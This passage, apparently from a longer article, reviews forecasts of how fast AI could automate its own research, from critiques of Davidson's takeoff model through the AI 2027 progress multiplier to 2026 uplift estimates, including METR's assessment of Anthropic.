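*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* contains a long critique by an unnamed reviewer, who admired the report but compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750. The reviewer mainly criticized the evidence for the gap of four orders of magnitude. Davidson had drawn partly on how much computation it takes to go from a middling to an excellent Go player. The reviewer objected that AI had already passed every human at Go while it could not begin to do many other jobs, and that the gap that matters runs from the easiest paid task for AI to the hardest.

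The reviewer suggested picturing this as the roboticist Hans Moravec's landscape, in which rising water gradually covers the higher ground of harder tasks. The reviewer also objected that several of Davidson's comparisons gave only a minimum for the gap, and minimums should not be averaged. If one comparison shows that the gap is at least three orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least five, then the gap is at least five, not the average of four.

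The full report partly answers this. It includes Moravec's landscape, and Davidson concedes there that comparisons within a single skill underestimate the gap, but he still used a weighted average to help arrive at his estimate of four. If the reviewer is right, takeoff would be slower than in the model, though the reviewer expected a new algorithmic trick to make it faster. Davidson put the probability of a substantial jump in progress around human level at about 6%.

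Another objection is to the model's use of effective compute, which assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of every chip by the same amount, however large the training run. The reviewer cited measurements of language models in which the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design it replaced grew with the computation used. If that trend continued from 10^24 to 10^36 operations, the advantage would grow about 150-fold. An r estimated from small image classifiers could then be far too low for the largest systems. Davidson knew that some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, but he still halved his estimate of r.

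The reviewer also wanted someone to test the model, for instance by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the following ten years. Scott Alexander raised a related worry on Astral Codex Ten, that with so many uncertain parameters, forecasters may keep adjusting them until the date of human-level AI matches prevailing opinion. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, since there was no prevailing opinion for it to match. When he tried the website, most changes moved the dates but still produced explosive growth. Alexander already thought Davidson's guess that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034 was much too late. Investment is publicly recorded, but Davidson knew of no straightforward way to measure value add.

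## The named multiplier in AI 2027 and the models that followed, 2025 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland avoided the problem of measuring research output by measuring time instead. Their *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) explains the reasoning behind the later part of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. They defined the "AI R&D progress multiplier" as the number of weeks a company would need, without help from any AI built after 2024, to match the software progress it makes in one week with that help.

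Computing power hardly grows in either case, since the largest training run might expand by 1% at most. The researchers working without AI help may still experiment on AIs and use them to generate training data, but may not use them to write code or suggest experiments.

Both cases also assume that OpenBrain's staff keeps growing along its earlier trend, regardless of how a real company's staffing changes. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier without improving its AI. If it dismissed researchers whom AI had made redundant, the hypothetical team working without AI would be smaller and slower.

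Under this definition, the multiplier becomes infinite once AIs make discoveries that people could never have made alone, because no number of weeks would be enough for people to match them. Kokotajlo and Lifland were not sure how to handle this. They suggested reading the multiplier of 1,000,000 that their scenario reaches by 2035 as a loose average across fields, including some where it is infinite.

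### Four values and their evidence

The forecast runs through four milestones. "Human-only time" is the median time that people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or more computing power:

| Milestone | Ability | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Codes as well as the best engineer, 30 times as fast | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does all AI research as well as the best researcher, 30 times as fast | 25 | 19 years |
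| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far better than any person at AI research | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far better than any person at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – |

The four years apply only if the first superhuman coder is not already a superhuman researcher, and AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that it will be.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had little evidence for the value of 25. They first listed the ways such an AI would speed up research and multiplied their guesses for each, which gave 417. They rejected that number because it felt too high. The same method had given 5.8 for the superhuman coder, which they kept and rounded down to 5.

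They then imagined OpenBrain's researchers working 30 times as fast, which would leave them a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers had given a median guess that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at the leading companies needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% gave a net speedup of about 7. (The formula in their footnote gives 26%, for a speedup of nearly 8.) They multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, and by roughly a half because identical AIs would share blind spots, to get 26.

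The 2.5 came from estimates by eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that a company staffed entirely by its best people would do research 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median people. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5, because a real company already employs some of its best people.

As a check, they used an earlier survey that asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. The typical estimate was that this would make AI progress 5 times as fast. Doubling this to count software alone, and multiplying by 2.5 again, gave 24. They found the agreement with their first result surprising, but both results include the same 2.5 from the same eight people. Without it, both methods give about 10, and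 each has an uncertainty range that spans more than a factor of ten.

The 250 also depends on estimates from those eight people. They thought that research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, accounted for a 3.25-fold difference between a company made up of its best people and one made up of its median people. A superintelligent researcher is by definition two such steps above the best person, which multiplies 25 by about 10. The final rise to 2,000 is a rough extrapolation from that.

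### Four years of research in five months

To get a date, Kokotajlo and Lifland divided human-only time by the multiplier, which rises along the way. Take the four years between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, and let the multiplier grow exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work advances:

| Year of human-only work | Multiplier during that year | Days it takes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 to 7.5 | 60 |
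| Second | 7.5 to 11.2 | 40 |
| Third | 11.2 to 16.7 | 27 |
| Fourth | 16.7 to 25 | 18 |

The total is 145 days, or 0.4 years. If the multiplier instead grows exponentially with calendar time, it is 0.32 years. The median in their simulation, including cases where the gap is zero, was 0.3 years.

The same division explains how the forecast could fit more than a century of human-only work into about a year. Diminishing returns enter through the human-only times, which lengthen from 4 to 19 to 95 years as research gets harder, but the multiplier rises even faster.

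### Amdahl's law

Some critics thought such multipliers were impossible because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI does nothing to speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can go at most ten times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that Amdahl's law holds only if researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same amounts. Suppose running experiments takes half of all research time and AI cannot shorten it. Amdahl's law then limits the multiplier to 2. But if AI also chose better experiments, so that researchers learned three times as much from each one, the limit would be 6.

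The reply is that better choices reduce the amount of work needed, which a calculation about the speed of fixed tasks leaves out. This is correct, but it makes the high multipliers depend on how far research taste can improve beyond that of the best human researchers. The authors' evidence on this was the eight answers, the very high salaries of top researchers, and an argument that human ability shows no sign of levelling off at the top.

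### From workers to speed

Davidson had thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland in his 2023 report, and they acknowledged that their treatment of diminishing returns was very similar to his. They guessed that r, the returns to research, was about 4, and cited Davidson's estimate of 2 for when AI does all AI research. They thought his efficiency measurements missed abilities that the old algorithms could not have reached with any amount of computation.

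AI 2027 did not present the multiplier as a version of Davidson's cognitive value add, which counts workers instead of measuring speed. Kokotajlo later converted labour into speed using the rule of thumb that coding speed rises as the square root of the amount of labour. Under this rule, four times as many engineers would write a given program twice as fast, and 100 times as many would write it ten times as fast.

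Research also speeds up by less than researchers do, because experiments need computing power. Kwa (2026) cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speed rises as researcher speed to the power 0.55. Under both rules, AI that helps as much as quadrupling the staff makes researchers twice as fast and research about 1.5 times as fast. Any of these factors (4, 2 or 1.5) could be called the speedup from AI.

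### Investment, and years of progress in one

Two other groups built on Davidson's model in 2025. Epoch AI developed GATE, a model of the whole economy in which investment pays for computing power, which leads to more automation, higher output and further investment. Unlike in Davidson's model, better software does not lead directly to more research, so takeoff is slower. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred Davidson's treatment of software and thought GATE's default ceiling on software efficiency, 10,000 times today's level, was far too low.

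Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, measured the speed of AI progress by how many years' worth would fit into one year. They began at the point where a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs thinking 30 times as fast. Their median guess was that software would then improve 8 times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, with a range from 2 to 32. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 25 for *AI 2027* includes a factor of 2.5 for talent, because their AIs match the best researchers, while Davidson and Houlden's match the average one. Without that factor it would be 10, which is close to Davidson and Houlden's 8.

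They disagreed more about what happens next. With a median r of 1.2, Davidson and Houlden expected the pace to rise only gradually, if at all. They put the chance of at least three years of progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20%. These are years of overall progress, half of which they attributed to growing computing power. Their model holds computing power fixed, so software would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one. By their rough comparison, a takeoff faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027* had a 20% chance.

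### The multiplier becomes "uplift"

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its models with a single one, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It also renamed the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift". Coding uplift is a separate and usually larger number, because coding is only part of research.

The group admitted a mistake in its earlier timelines model, which forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. That model had implicitly assumed that software never gets harder to improve, so a constant uplift of 2x would have permanently doubled software's growth rate, whereas in Davidson's model such a boost fades. The takeoff forecast had avoided this mistake by using longer and longer human-only times.

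With median settings, the expected date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributed about two of those five years to a weaker effect from early automation. Part of this came from the correction for diminishing returns, and the rest from lower estimates of uplift on the way to the superhuman coder. A programming error had helped inflate the earlier estimates. Another year came from counting computing power for experiments as an input to research, since the old model counted only labour.

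A runaway takeoff is also less likely in the new model. In *AI 2027*, once AI does all the research, each doubling of the multiplier takes about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case, when only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer. The doublings get faster in only 38% of simulations.

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built a version with eight. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, he deliberately kept to Amdahl's law. Under that law, if AI automates a share f of the tasks, research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, which is also the minimum gain in Davidson's model. Kwa assumed AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI research by January 2026, which gives a labour uplift of 1.33x to 2x.

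In Kwa's model, the uplift to labour is 100x at 99% automation. But labour has a fairly small weight, so with a fixed supply of people and chips, research would go only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast. He still expected research output to grow at least 300-fold by 2035, because the supply of chips also keeps growing. His model doesn't represent research taste separately, so it leaves out the main way around Amdahl's law that Kokotajlo and Lifland had proposed.

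### Uplift as evidence

Until mid-2026, the AI Futures Project forecast the automation of coding by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Nobody knew what length would correspond to full automation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore gave the most weight to coding uplift, previously an output of the model. It estimated how quickly the part of uplift above 1 doubles and extrapolated to the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

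Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at the automated coder. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months. The evidence for the starting value was contradictory. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, while Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4x in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the choice makes a large difference:

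| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Months to the automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 |

METR thought its result was too low because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer shows how much they get done.

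The Anthropic figure is probably too high. In an earlier METR trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The doubling time is also poorly supported. It relies partly on a rise from 1.25x to 4x in Anthropic's surveys over seven months, but the first number is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

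Kwa tried to estimate the uplift without self-reports. Anthropic had announced that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8x. Applying Greenblatt's exponent to that uplift makes research 1.8 times as fast. Kwa settled on about 2.5x for researchers because some of the extra code is padding or barely useful, and he noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with him. If AI uses nearly twice as many lines for the same job, which he considered plausible, the uplift drops to around 2x.

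### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a direct estimate for one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining model performance, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

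*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR also compared two periods, whereas *AI 2027* defines the multiplier by comparing research with and without AI at the same time. If research has become harder since 2024, unaided researchers would be slower now than they were then, and METR's comparison would understate the multiplier.

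Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the part due to AI at 1.7x, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Under their August model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. All of them now expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

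They stressed that speeding up overall progress by 1.7x is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If half of progress comes from growth in computing power that AI does not affect, software must improve roughly 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent, researchers would have to be almost five times as productive to achieve that. The *AI 2027* multiplier would then be 2.4, about halfway from 1 to the superhuman coder's 5 on a logarithmic scale.

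By then Anthropic had written a similar ratio into its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 definition of transformative AI used a tenfold acceleration of the economy, describes the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. Her conclusion depends on counting the whole doubling, because the 1.7x due to AI alone would fall short.
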